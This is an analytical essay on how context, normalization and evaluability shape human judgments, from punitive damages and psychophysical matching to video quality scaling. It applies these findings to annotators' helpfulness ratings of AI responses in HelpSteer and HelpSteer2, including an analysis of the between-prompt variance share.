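People read one case and decided on a punishment before seeing the other. They then read the second case, said whether it deserved more, less or the same punishment as the first, and judged it on the same scale. A third of them rated punishment from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe), and the rest named an amount in dollars. The researchers could therefore compare how people judged an injury on its own with how others judged it after reading about a fraud.

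The median award for injuries rose in all three cases when people compared the injury with a financial case instead of seeing it alone, from an average of $1 million to $2.25 million. The median award for financial losses did not change significantly in any of the cases. The 0-to-8 ratings followed the same pattern, and so did judgments about good causes. For example, people would pay more for a programme to detect skin cancer in farm workers after considering a fund for dolphins than when they considered the programme alone.

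Sunstein and colleagues explain this by what they call normalization. People who see one injury judge it against other injuries, so their general view that physical harm is worse than financial harm hardly affects the answer. That view matters again when they have to compare a physical harm with a financial one. Comparisons within a category should be more stable. Severe burns seem worse than a sprained ankle whether people see the cases separately or together, because they judge both against other injuries either way.

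Sunstein and colleagues conclude that the outrage itself depends on the comparison, because the dollar amounts changed along with the ratings. Language could explain a change in ratings alone, since people call an eagle large and a cabin small without believing that eagles are bigger than cabins. But a dollar should mean the same amount whatever the case.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that. Everyone who judged a second case had just named a figure for the first and said which case deserved more. Someone who had fined the car seller $1 million and thought the child's injury was worse had to name a larger sum to be consistent, even if the comparison made her no angrier. The result also may not apply to annotation, because an annotator who rates a poem and then a medical answer doesn't have to decide which is better and may keep using a separate standard for each.

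### Turning outrage into dollars

Sunstein and colleagues distinguish normalization from what they call the translation problem, which arises when people have to express a judgment in a unit with no natural connection to it. Their formula for punitive awards is

$$\text{award in dollars} = \text{outrageousness} \times \text{severity of harm} \times \text{translation factor}$$

The translation factor converts the desire to punish into money, and people have little idea what it should be. In an earlier study, *Assessing Punitive Damages (with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law)*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1998) asked people to judge personal-injury cases. Average judgments of how outrageous the conduct was, and of how severely to punish it, were much the same for rich and poor, old and young, and men and women. But dollar awards varied enormously. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein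 (2024) gives the example of groups that all rate a case 4 out of 6 but award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. Even after discussing the same case, different mock juries sometimes gave awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

The same thing happens when people rate the brightness of lights with any numbers they like. One person might call two lights 10 and 2, while another calls them 40 and 8. Both judge the first light to be five times as bright, but they use different units. Agreement improves if the experimenter assigns one standard light a fixed number, called a modulus. In their chatbot experiment, Santhanam and colleagues similarly provided a standard reply with a value of 100, and agreement usually rose.

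Translation can make awards inconsistent even when nobody has changed their standards. One jury might award $1 million in case A and another $5 million in case B, although both would consider A worse. A single jury using the same translation factor for both cases would have given the larger award in A. Normalization would still be a problem with a single jury, because it affects the judgment before anyone converts it into a number.

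A 0-to-4 scale with a description of each score largely avoids the translation problem, since it has fixed ends and everyone knows roughly what a 4 means. But it doesn't prevent normalization, as the shifts on the 0-to-8 punishment scale show, and it may even make normalization harder to notice. Annotators who share the same idea of a good rhyme and of a good medical answer will agree closely on both scores, and a developer could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the scores are comparable.

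### Scarves, coats and ice cream

When people judge two things separately, the one everyone agrees is worth less can get the higher rating. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 83 students to imagine receiving a gift from a friend. For some it was a $45 wool scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and for others a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. On a scale from 0 to 6, the students rated the scarf giver's generosity at 5.63 and the coat giver's at 5.00.

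The scarf is 89% of the way up its price range, and the coat is only 1% of the way up its own. Under range-frequency theory, spending another $5 would probably also raise the scarf's rating more than the coat's, because it would take the scarf to the top of its range but move the coat up by only one percentage point.

In Hsee's second study, 69 students stated the most they would pay for a serving of ice cream. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, so the cup looked underfilled. The other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim. Some students saw only one serving, and others saw both.

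| How students saw the servings | 8 ounces, underfilled cup | 7 ounces, overfilled cup |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Together | $1.85 | $1.56 |

Students who saw only one serving would pay more for the smaller amount, while those who saw both would pay more for the larger. Hsee found the same reversal with dinnerware. People who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones.

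Hsee explains these results with the evaluability hypothesis. When people judge something alone, they rely on attributes that are easy to evaluate, even if others matter more. An attribute is hard to evaluate when people don't know what values are normal. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see that a cup is not full. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes an experiment in which people considered two candidates for a job programming in an unfamiliar language. One had written 70 programs in it and had a grade average of 2.5 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw the candidates separately offered more to the one with better grades, because they knew what a good grade was but not whether 70 programs was a lot.

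The prompt gives annotators a standard for judging an AI response. An annotator can see fairly easily whether a response does everything the user asked, but she would struggle to put a figure on how much good it does. A four-line rhyme can fully satisfy a small request, while a medical answer that leaves out one warning looks incomplete even if it is far more useful. The HelpSteer2 guidelines in effect tell annotators to judge how fully a response meets the request, so it would be a mistake to read their scores as measures of how much good it does.

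### Should judgments agree across categories?

The *Stanford Law Review* published *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* in 2002 along with several replies. In one, *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells accept the experiment but doubt that real courts are so incoherent. They argue that the legal system would be close to collapse if its judgments were as incoherent as the experiment suggests. Juries seldom award punitive damages, mostly reserve them for intentional wrongdoing, and set amounts closely related to the compensation.

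Yet their own data on real awards gave the theory some support. Juries set punitive damages at about the same multiple of compensatory damages whether or not anyone had been hurt, whereas judges set a much higher multiple in cases of bodily injury. We would expect this difference if judges, who see many kinds of cases, compare across categories and juries do not. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has shown that judges make these comparisons without prompting.

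Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002), in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, reply that awards can be predictable and still incoherent. Compensation is typically higher for commercial fraud than for personal injury. If juries use compensation as an anchor for punitive awards, they will predictably punish fraud more heavily, even when they would consider the injury worse if they saw both cases. The paper also gives little weight to the lack of public outrage. It doubts that anyone would care if a presidential candidate gave a speech about inconsistent punitive awards. People quickly notice unequal treatment of two similar cases, but they rarely think to compare an injury with a fraud.

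In *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, the legal scholar Mark Kelman questions whether people should want this kind of coherence. He agrees that judgments depend on what people compare things with, but denies that the wider comparison is always better. After the September 11 attacks, he writes, many people were no longer upset by a child's cheating at school or an overpriced car repair. He considers this a temporary madness, not an improvement in judgment. Someone who responds to every misfortune by thinking that it isn't cancer has lost the ability to respond sensibly to ordinary life.

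His point applies to annotation. An annotator who compared every rhyme with life-saving medical advice might give all rhymes a 1, and her ratings would no longer distinguish neat rhymes from clumsy ones. A five-point scale that covers everything has less room for differences within each kind. Judging each thing against its own kind is probably the better method for choosing the best response to a single prompt.

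Sunstein and colleagues concede much of this. They say they never called such judgments irrational, and they agree that coherence is only one value among several. They maintain only that incoherence is a real problem in punishment and that the legal system should correct the worst anomalies.

### Is joint evaluation closer to the truth?

For the ice cream, the answer is clearly yes. Eight ounces is more than seven, and people act on that only when they can see both servings. But the experiment works because Hsee knew the right answer in advance. Nobody knows the right answer when comparing a child's injury with a fraudulent car sale, or a rhyme with a dose of paracetamol.

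Sunstein and colleagues still regard the joint judgments as better, because they take account of a difference that people consider important but overlook when they see only one case. They also think most people would have more confidence in a judgment made in a broad context. But they oppose showing comparison cases to juries, partly because lawyers could raise or lower an award by choosing which case to use for comparison. An injury may look worse beside a fraud and milder beside a murder. Judging two things together therefore replaces one context with another, and the result depends on which two are paired. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) supports this with experiments in which adding a third option changed the reversals.

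Sometimes there is good reason to trust either separate or joint judgments. In a study Hsee describes, business students considered job offers. When they saw the offers separately, they favoured a lower salary that matched their colleagues' over a higher salary at a firm that paid similar people even more. When they saw the offers together, they favoured the higher salary. Comparing the offers draws attention to the money, which the student would get to spend. But once at a firm, she would compare her pay with her colleagues', not with the offer she turned down.

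Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot for a birthday rhyme never sees the medical answer that someone else received, so a separate rating may describe her satisfaction better than a joint one would. But separate ratings leave out something important for a developer who must choose which of the two responses to keep as training data.

### What ratings of AI answers should look like

If annotators judge each response against its own kind, average ratings should differ little from one prompt to the next. A simple model makes the prediction more precise. Let *m*ᵢ be the quality of a typical response to prompt *i*, and let *d*ᵢⱼ be how much better or worse than that response *j* is. The rating is then

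$$r_{ij} = a + (1-\lambda)\,m_i + d_{ij}$$

where *a* is a constant and λ measures how far the annotator adjusts for the kind of request. At λ = 0 she applies one standard to everything. At λ = 1 she judges each response purely against its own kind, and *m*ᵢ drops out. The between-prompt share, the fraction of the variation in ratings that lies between prompts and not among responses to the same prompt, is

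$$\frac{(1-\lambda)^2 V_m}{(1-\lambda)^2 V_m + V_d}$$

where *V*ₘ is the variance of *m* and *V*_d the variance of *d*. Suppose the two variances are equal, so that half of the true variation in quality lies between prompts. An annotator who adjusts halfway (λ = 0.5) reduces the share from 50% to 20%, and one who adjusts four-fifths of the way reduces it to about 4%.

The share could stay above zero even if every annotator judges each response against its own kind. For a hard mathematics problem, annotators probably compare a response with a correct solution rather than a typical AI attempt, so responses to a prompt that most models fail would still get low ratings. A small share wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because responses to different prompts might be about equally good. Better evidence would be two responses to different prompts that get the same rating when judged separately, even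 though nearly everyone prefers the same one when they see both.

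## What happens when people compare unlike things directly?

The most direct way to find out whether people can compare a rhyme with a medical answer is to show them both and ask which is better. Researchers in other fields have asked for comparisons that sound at least as strange. Psychologists who study the senses have people adjust a sound until it is as loud as a light is bright. Engineers ask viewers whether a compressed video of a balloon looks better than one of a market. People can do both tasks, and their answers are surprisingly orderly, though it is harder to say whether the answers are right.

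### Matching a sound to a light

Almost a century ago, Erich von Hornbostel had three people match musical notes and smells to shades of grey. He wrote that anyone could find on a piano "that tone which sounds as bright as lilac smells", although people generally thought the task was nonsense at first. According to *What, if anything, can be considered an amodal sensory dimension?*, the matches appeared to be transitive, meaning that a note and a smell that matched the same grey also matched each other.

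Stevens, who devised the classification of measurement scales, turned this kind of task into a measurement method called cross-modality matching. Stevens and Greenbaum, in *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment*, describe an experiment in which ten people adjusted a noise until it seemed as loud as a patch of light seemed bright, for each of eight levels of light. In another session they adjusted the light to match the noise.

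The method provides a check on a theory. Stevens held that a sensation grows as a power of the physical intensity that causes it. If a sound of intensity *I* has loudness *aI*ᵐ and a light of intensity *J* has brightness *bJ*ⁿ, then the two match when these are equal. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log I = \frac{n}{m}\log J + \frac{1}{m}\log\frac{b}{a}$$

On logarithmic axes, the matches should therefore fall on a straight line with slope *n*/*m*. Researchers can estimate *m* and *n* by having people assign numbers to sounds alone and to lights alone, then check whether the matches have the predicted slope. For example, if *m* is 0.6 and *n* is 0.3, the slope is 0.5, so a light a hundred times as intense should match a sound ten times as intense.

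In *Growth of sensation on seven continua as measured by force of handgrip*, Stevens, Mack and Stevens (1960) had people squeeze a handle to match the felt intensity of an electric current, a light, a noise, a tone or a vibration. The separate scales for these sensations predicted the form of all five sets of matches. Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021) report in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* that other researchers have tested the predicted slopes directly only a few times, but that those results also matched the predictions.

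This is good evidence that people aren't matching at random, though the slopes are less exact than the theory suggests. People tend to narrow the range of whatever they adjust, so the slope depends on whether they control the sound or the light. The same thing happens when they match numbers to sensations. The exponent was 0.87 when people assigned numbers to the durations of noises, but 1.20 when they adjusted the durations to match given numbers. The effect tends to be larger when the task is harder, and Stevens and Greenbaum suspect that having to wait more than eight seconds between the light and the sound increased it in one experiment.

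### Equal steps or equal strength?

The predicted slope depends only on the exponents, so the test doesn't check the constant at the end of the equation, which determines which sound matches which light. If people always set the sound three times as loud as it ought to be, every match would shift by the same amount on the logarithmic axis and the slope would not change. Agreement between the exponents therefore can't show that a matched sound and light are equally intense.

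Psychologists have two explanations of how people make such matches. According to mapping theory, they place loudness and brightness on a common scale of sensation and find where the two are equal. According to relation theory, they compare only ratios. A passage quoted in *Sensory translation between audition and vision* explains this by analogy with physical measurement. Nobody can say whether a mass in grams is greater than a length in centimetres, but one mass can be twice another, just as one length can be twice another. People may likewise judge that one light exceeds another by as much as one sound exceeds another, even if there is no fact about whether the light is as bright as the sound is loud. Shepard's *Psychological relations and psychophysical scales* (1981) is one of the main sources for relation theory.

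If relation theory is right, people have something like difference comparability without level comparability. An annotator could judge that replacing the clumsy rhyme with the neat one is a smaller improvement than replacing the wrong dose with the correct one, even if she had no basis for ranking the neat rhyme against the correct dose.

Ellermeier and colleagues tested whether people use ratios consistently between hearing and sight. Starting from a dim grey square, a participant might make a noise twice as loud as the square was bright, and then make a square three times as bright as that noise was loud. On other trials she tripled first and then doubled. If her ratios were consistent, she should end at the same brightness in both orders. They ran 40 such tests, two for each of 20 people, one starting from a light and the other from a sound. The order made a significant difference in seven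 tests, when chance alone would produce about four. Many of the other results were too weak to be clear evidence that order made no difference.

Participants also matched the noise to the square and then made a square six times as bright as that noise was loud. This should have the same result as doubling and tripling, but the results differed significantly in 17 of the 40 tests. About three-quarters of the participants made a larger increase when told "six times" than when they doubled and tripled. People can therefore use "two times" and "three times" in an orderly way even though doubling and tripling doesn't give the same result as "six times".

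Ellermeier and colleagues conclude that people judge loudness and brightness on a common ratio scale. But their main test, like the slope test, would come out the same if the match between the senses were arbitrary. Suppose a sound someone calls equal to a light is *k* times as strong, and a light she calls equal to a sound is *h* times as strong. If she picks a sound twice as strong as a light, and then a light three times as strong as that sound, she multiplies the original brightness by 2*k* × 3*h*. Tripling first and then doubling multiplies it by 3*k* × 2*h*. Both equal 6*kh*, whatever *k* and *h* are. The researchers leave open whether people use equivalent reference points for the two senses.

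### Does a direct comparison escape the effects of context?

Ratings depend on what else a person has seen. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, found that people can avoid this by comparing two things directly when the things are of the same kind, but not when they are of different kinds.

The experiments used squares filled with dots, which looked darker the more dots they had. Everyone saw the same six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, plus five others that were mostly sparse for some people and mostly dense for the rest. A pattern with 40 dots was darker than eight of the other ten in the sparse set but only three in the dense set. As range-frequency theory predicts, people who rated one pattern at a time gave the six shared patterns different ratings in the two sets.

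In a second experiment, people judged the difference or ratio between the darkness of two patterns. Mellers and Birnbaum used these judgments to work out how dark each pattern seemed, and the results did not depend on which set people had seen. The context had apparently changed only how people used the rating scale, not how dark the patterns looked to them.

In the third experiment, people compared the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle. This time the inferred darkness of a pattern depended on the other patterns in the set. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that people compare the pattern's standing among the patterns with the circle's standing among the circles. Someone who had seen mostly sparse patterns would therefore tend to match the 40-dot pattern to a larger circle than someone who had seen mostly dense ones.

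If people judge each text against others of its kind, a cross-prompt comparison could reproduce the separate standards it was supposed to avoid. An annotator might choose a neat rhyme over a correct dose because the first is excellent for a rhyme and the second is ordinary for a medical answer. Her choice would then depend on the quality of the other rhymes and medical answers she had read.

In the experiments on punitive damages, by contrast, comparing an injury with a fraud led people to punish the injury more severely. One explanation is that most people already believe physical injury is worse than financial loss, while hardly anyone has a view on whether darkness outranks size. People may rely most on an item's position within its own kind when they have no other basis for the comparison. Whether annotators have another basis probably depends on the prompts and their instructions.

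### Why separate scales need a link

Engineers who develop image and video compression need to know how much each method damages the picture. They usually have viewers compare versions of the same scene, because this is easier than comparing a picture of a balloon with one of a market, and then convert the choices into scores. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk et al., 2019) defines one unit as the gap at which 75% of viewers choose the better version. At two units, 91% choose it, and at three, 97% do. The formula uses a normal distribution where the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic one, but the two usually give similar scores.

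Suppose we apply the same method to the rhymes and the medical answers, and 75% of annotators prefer the neat rhyme to the clumsy one and 75% prefer the correct dose to the wrong one. Each pair is then one unit apart. If the rhymes score 1 and 0, the medical answers could score 1 and 0 or 11 and 10, and both sets of scores would fit the choices perfectly. The formula uses only the score differences between responses that someone has compared, so adding the same amount to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the fit. More same-prompt comparisons therefore can't determine how the rhymes' scores relate to those of the medical answers.

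Comparing responses across prompts can test whether a common scale exists and, if it does, line up the scores. If 75% of annotators also prefer the correct dose to the neat rhyme, the correct dose must score 2, which puts the wrong dose at 1, level with the neat rhyme. Annotators should then split evenly between the neat rhyme and the wrong dose, which a developer could check by asking them. If nearly everyone chose the neat rhyme, no set of four scores would fit all the choices, and the developer would have evidence against a single scale with this formula.

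Engineers can also align scores across scenes by giving each scene's undamaged original a score of 0. This is reasonable when quality means freedom from damage. But viewers mostly compare videos that differ only slightly in compression, so a badly damaged video's score depends on a chain of comparisons leading back to the original, and errors accumulate along the chain.

Most prompts have no undamaged original. A developer could write an ideal response to each one and give them all the same score, but this would assume that an ideal birthday rhyme is exactly as good as an ideal answer about paracetamol. That assumption might be acceptable if "quality" means only how completely a response meets the request.

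### Comparing videos of different scenes

In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues tested what comparisons between different scenes add, using 60 compressed videos made from five originals. Fifteen people watched each video beside its original and rated how degraded it looked, from 0 to 100. Other viewers compared different versions of the same scene. Another 15 people compared videos of different scenes at the same bitrate (the amount of data per second).

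The researchers also had 15 people make additional comparisons within scenes, about as many as the others had made between scenes. This let the researchers tell whether any improvement came from linking the scenes or just from having more data. The table compares the two sets of scores.

| Measure | With extra same-scene comparisons | With cross-scene comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between scores and ratings, all scenes together | 0.925 | 0.979 |
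| Rating points per unit, market scene | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Rating points per unit, bistro scene | 9.4 | 8.4 |

Within each scene, the comparison scores and average ratings lay close to a straight line, but without cross-scene comparisons the lines had quite different slopes. A one-unit gap in comparison scores corresponded to 5.6 rating points for the market and 9.4 for the bistro, the lowest and highest of the five scenes. The cross-scene comparisons brought the five lines much closer together. They also made the scores more precise. The researchers calculated an average confidence interval for each of four bitrates in each scene, and 17 of the 20 intervals were narrower with cross-scene comparisons than with extra same-scene ones, a few by more than 60%.

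The links therefore made gaps more comparable between scenes, as measured against the ratings. But the ratings may not be the right standard. Zerman and colleagues suspect that people who rate a video compare it with everything they have seen, including other scenes. If viewers are generally more forgiving of damage in a busy picture, ratings and cross-scene comparisons would share that bias and could agree because of it.

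The viewers also had a much easier task than someone comparing a rhyme with a medical answer. A training session had shown them what compression damage looks like, and the experimenters asked them to judge quality "in terms of compression artifacts", so it did not matter whether they would rather look at a balloon or a market. All the videos had the same kind of damage, and every scene had an original without it. In Chang's terms, the experimenters had fixed the covering consideration before the comparisons began.

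### Are comparisons between scenes less reliable?

*Learning to Rank for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2013) warns that viewers find it much harder to say which of two images is better when both are about equally damaged, especially if they show different things. Viewers can easily see a large difference in damage, whatever the images show. The paper therefore proposes having people judge only the easy pairs.

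Easy pairs reveal little about the size of a gap, though. If everyone prefers one image, the gap could be four units or forty. Estimating the offset between two scenes precisely requires hard pairs, on which viewers disagree. The same would apply to prompts. Almost everyone would choose the neat rhyme over a dangerous medical answer, but this puts only a loose limit on the offset. Comparing the rhyme with a decent medical answer would give a tighter estimate, if people could choose consistently.

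Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues expected choices to vary more when people compared images of different scenes, and tested this with ten groups of six images. Ten people made six comparisons within scenes and four between scenes in every group. They found no significant difference in how much the choices varied. Viewers took an average of 3.9 seconds over the cross-scene comparisons and 3.3 seconds over the others, a difference that could also be due to chance. With so few people and images, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, viewers evidently were not just guessing when the scenes differed.

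The researchers also used cross-scene comparisons to correct the scores in TID2013, a collection of 3,000 damaged images. Its creators had gathered more than 500,000 comparisons, all between versions of the same scene, and scored each image by how often it won. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe an extension that added 15,000 comparisons between different scenes or with undamaged originals and produced substantially different scores.

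They propose ratings as an alternative source of links. If people rate images from two scenes on the same scale, those ratings can connect the scenes even if nobody compares them directly. In a simulation with ten observers and a fifth of the ratings missing, the average error was 0.207 units, compared with 0.200 for a full set of linked comparisons. But the simulated ratings were the true scores plus random noise. A real annotator who judges each response against others of its kind would add an offset to every response to a prompt, and using her ratings as links would build those offsets into the combined scale.

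Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, combined TID2013 with three other collections into a set of 4,159 images. This took only 6,000 new comparisons from 20 people, who could look at the undamaged originals while choosing. To test the combined scale, the researchers repeatedly left out a tenth of the pairs that linked different collections and predicted which image in each pair most viewers had preferred. The predictions were right for 97% of pairs at least one unit apart on the scale.

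They also tried to do without the links by training a neural network to give every image a common score and convert that score into each collection's original scores. This should have made the common scores comparable across collections, but for pairs from different collections, their correlation with people's choices was only 0.27. Training a model on unconnected scales evidently doesn't always align them. A better network might still succeed, and developers have since tried related ideas with reward models.

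### How many links are needed?

Cross-scene comparisons take time that viewers could use for comparisons within scenes. Zerman, Valenzise and Smolic (2019), in *Analysing the Impact of Cross-Content Pairs on Pairwise Comparison Scaling*, looked for the best mix of the two. They used the earlier comparisons of 60 videos and a similar set of comparisons of 32 three-dimensional videos made from two originals. They repeatedly drew random samples of the comparisons, calculated scores from each sample and measured how closely the scores followed the ratings.

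Same-scene comparisons mattered more than cross-scene ones. In the larger set, adding 100 cross-scene comparisons improved the stability of the results about as much as adding 13 same-scene ones. The scores became accurate only once each video had at least about four or five same-scene comparisons. Beyond that point, the mixture made little difference to average accuracy, but including some cross-scene comparisons made the results more stable. The most accurate mixtures averaged 15% cross-scene comparisons in one set and 22% in the other, and the paper recommends about 20%.

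A developer shouldn't apply this figure to prompts. Every sample in the study included all the comparisons with the undamaged originals, and every original had a score of 0, so the scenes were already connected and the cross-scene comparisons only strengthened the connection. Without such originals, only cross-prompt comparisons can connect the prompts. Connecting 10,000 prompts would take at least 9,999 links, with enough annotators judging each one to make the offset reliable. The study also had only two scenes in one set and five in the other, and the researchers could not say how the best proportion changes as the number of scenes grows.

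### Can people agree and still be wrong?

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use a scale on which an image scores higher if more people choose it. The 97% accuracy of the combined collection also refers to predicting what most viewers prefer. Majority preference is a reasonable standard for picture quality, because a picture that looks undamaged to nearly everyone has served its purpose. It is not enough for judging answers about the dose of a medicine, since most annotators could prefer a confident but dangerous answer.

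Tasks with a known answer show that people can agree with one another and still be wrong. One such task is matching the durations of a light and a sound, which a clock can check. In an experiment by Stevens and Greenbaum, ten people saw a red light for between 0.3 and 5 seconds and then tried to make a noise of the same length. The lights lasted 1.55 seconds on average, but the noises lasted only 1.13. For a 5-second light, the average noise lasted 3 seconds. In other experiments, too, participants agreed that a sound seemed to last longer than a light, even though both had the same duration.

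Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which people judged quantities with known true values. For distances between cities, scores based on comparisons had a correlation of 0.95 with the truth, and ratings did slightly better at 0.98. For the pitch of piano notes, comparisons did better, at 0.94 against 0.89 for ratings. Neither method worked well for the number of spelling mistakes in a text, with correlations of 0.48 for comparisons and 0.57 for ratings. Spelling mistakes are easy to define and can be counted. If people's choices follow even this feature only loosely, a developer has little reason to assume that their choices between whole responses will reliably reflect accuracy or usefulness.

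Examiners have a further problem when they compare scripts from two different exams, because one exam may be harder. Suppose two students are equally good at mathematics, but one answers half of a hard exam correctly and the other answers three-quarters of an easier one correctly. Examiners might all choose the second script. They would be right that it contains a larger share of correct work, but wrong to conclude that the second student is better at mathematics. To judge the students, they would have to estimate how much harder the first exam was, and they could all underestimate it.

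Prompts also differ in difficulty. A partial solution to a research problem in mathematics may show far more skill than a perfect answer to a school exercise, but it doesn't fully meet the user's request. If annotators comparing the two all judged how fully each response met its request, they could agree completely, and a developer who used their choices to find the more capable model would still draw the wrong conclusion.

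## What do ratings of AI answers show?

If raters used a separate standard for each prompt, little of the variation in ratings would lie between prompts. Two public datasets give opposite results on this. About a quarter of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts in HelpSteer, but almost none does in HelpSteer2, even though the same company collected both with nearly identical definitions of helpfulness.

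### How to compute the between-prompt share

The obvious method is to see how much the average rating varies from prompt to prompt and compare that with the total variation. This overstates the share. Even if every prompt had responses of the same underlying quality, the average of two or four ratings would vary by chance. The usual estimate, called an intraclass correlation, subtracts the variation that chance would produce. With *k* responses to each prompt, it is

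$$\text{share} = \frac{B}{B+W}, \qquad B = V - \frac{W}{k}$$

where *W* is the variance among responses to the same prompt and *V* is the variance of the prompt averages. The table applies the formula to the original ratings of the rhymes and the medical answers, and then to the same four numbers grouped differently.

| | Original ratings | Regrouped ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the rhyme prompt | 4 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
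| Responses to the dose prompt | 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Prompt averages | 3 and 2 | 3.5 and 1.5 |
| *W*, variance within prompts | 2 | 0.5 |
| *V*, variance of the averages | 0.5 | 2 |
| *B* = *V* − *W*/2 | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| Between-prompt share | −0.33 | 0.78 |

A true share of variance can't be negative. The estimate of −0.33 means the two averages are closer together than chance would usually make them. Two prompts are far too few to conclude anything, but small negative estimates also occur in real data when the true share is near zero.

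The share is also the correlation between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. If the share is 0.26 and one response scores a point above the overall average, we should expect another response to that prompt to score about a quarter of a point above average. If the share were zero, one response's rating would not help us predict the other's.

### A quarter in one dataset, almost nothing in the other

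Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the share for helpfulness ratings in both datasets.

| Ratings | Prompts | Share (95% interval) | Reliability | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, validation set | 378 | 0.26 (0.20 to 0.33) | 0.62 or 0.83 | 0.42 or 0.32 |
| HelpSteer, training set | 7,485 | 0.24 (0.22 to 0.25) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| HelpSteer2, training set | 10,160 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.73 | 0.02 |
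| HelpSteer2, validation set | 519 | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) | 0.71 | −0.01 |

Reliability is the fraction of the variation in ratings that reflects the responses rather than who happened to rate them. Random disagreement between raters makes responses to the same prompt look more different than they are, which lowers the share. Dividing the share by the reliability roughly corrects for this. In HelpSteer only one person rated each response, so nobody can measure how well its raters agreed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead used four plausible reliability values taken from HelpSteer2's raters, which gave adjusted shares from 0.32 to 0.55 for the validation set. HelpSteer2's own share is close to zero, so the correction hardly changes it.

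Some of HelpSteer2's prompts are multi-turn conversations, while all of HelpSteer's are single requests. This difference doesn't explain the contrast, because HelpSteer2's share is 0.01 in the training set and −0.07 in the validation set when only single-turn prompts are included.

Helpfulness ratings, on a 0-to-4 scale, have a standard deviation of 0.98 in HelpSteer and 1.27 in HelpSteer2. The underlying prompt averages therefore have a standard deviation of about half a point in HelpSteer, where the share is 0.24, and about 0.2 points in HelpSteer2.

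### How the annotators worked

For *HelpSteer*, a model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. The annotation company Scale AI wrote about half of the prompts, and templates generated the rest. Many were tasks such as summarizing a passage or extracting information from it. Annotators had to pass an English assessment and a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. They were supposed to rate each response independently of the others, but their instructions described the task as rating "a variable number of outputs" for a prompt, so one person may well have rated several responses to the same prompt.

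For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues took more than 95% of the prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. They collected two responses to each prompt, each from a different source. The sources included human writers, who supplied about 6% of the responses, and models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters.

Two more people rated a response if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed best, and averaged and rounded them. They dropped a prompt if the raters were still more than 2 points apart on either response, which removed about 10% of the data. Scale AI also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. In total, the published dataset leaves out about half of the ratings collected.

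### Why is HelpSteer2's share so small?

One reason the share of variance between prompts is lower in HelpSteer2 is that its responses came from models of very different ability, so responses to the same prompt differ more. Its variance within prompts is about 1.6, compared with about 0.7 in HelpSteer. If prompts differed in average quality as much as they do in HelpSteer, this larger variance would lower the share to about 0.13. The observed share is 0.02, with an interval that ends at 0.04, so there must be another reason too.

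Part of the explanation may be that HelpSteer's share is misleadingly high. If one person rated all four responses to a prompt, a strict annotator would lower all four ratings and make the prompt's responses look worse. If annotators' strictness had a standard deviation of half a point, this alone could produce HelpSteer's entire share. Averaging three people's ratings would shrink the effect in HelpSteer2 and, together with the wider spread of responses, bring the share there down to about 0.05, only slightly above the interval.

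Strictness probably doesn't explain all of the differences between prompts' average ratings, though. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared HelpSteer's human ratings with scores from reward models, which have no information about who rated what. For each prompt, they took a model's average score on half of the responses and the human average on the other half. Across prompts, these averages had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between human averages on the two halves. Unless strict annotators tended to get particular kinds of prompts, this suggests that some HelpSteer prompts got better responses than others.

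Alternatively, HelpSteer2's annotators, who rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, may have judged each partly against the other. Even weak contrast of this kind pushes the two ratings apart and makes the share smaller. For example, if the qualities of the two responses had a correlation of 0.26, and each extra point of quality in one response lowered the other's rating by 0.13 points, the two effects would cancel and the share would be zero. The rating procedure could therefore hide real differences between prompts and produce a share of zero.

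However, the two responses had the same helpfulness score on about 27% of prompts, so annotators didn't simply put the better response at the top of the scale and the worse one at the bottom. If contrast had completely determined the ratings, the share would be close to −1.

Annotators may also have rated each response against their idea of a good answer to that prompt, regardless of the other response. HelpSteer2's guidelines call for this, but HelpSteer's guidelines define a score of 4 in the same words. Rating this way could keep the share low in both datasets, but the wording can't explain why the share is so much lower in one than in the other.

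Responses to different prompts in HelpSteer2 may have been about equally good on average. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge them, and this may have excluded some of the hardest requests. But they also chose prompts of varied complexity and gave the most complex ones double weight. Models should do worse on those by a fixed standard, yet helpfulness ratings have a correlation of only −0.08 with the length of the prompt and −0.05 with the number of turns. This is weak evidence that annotators made allowances for harder requests, because length is a crude measure of difficulty.

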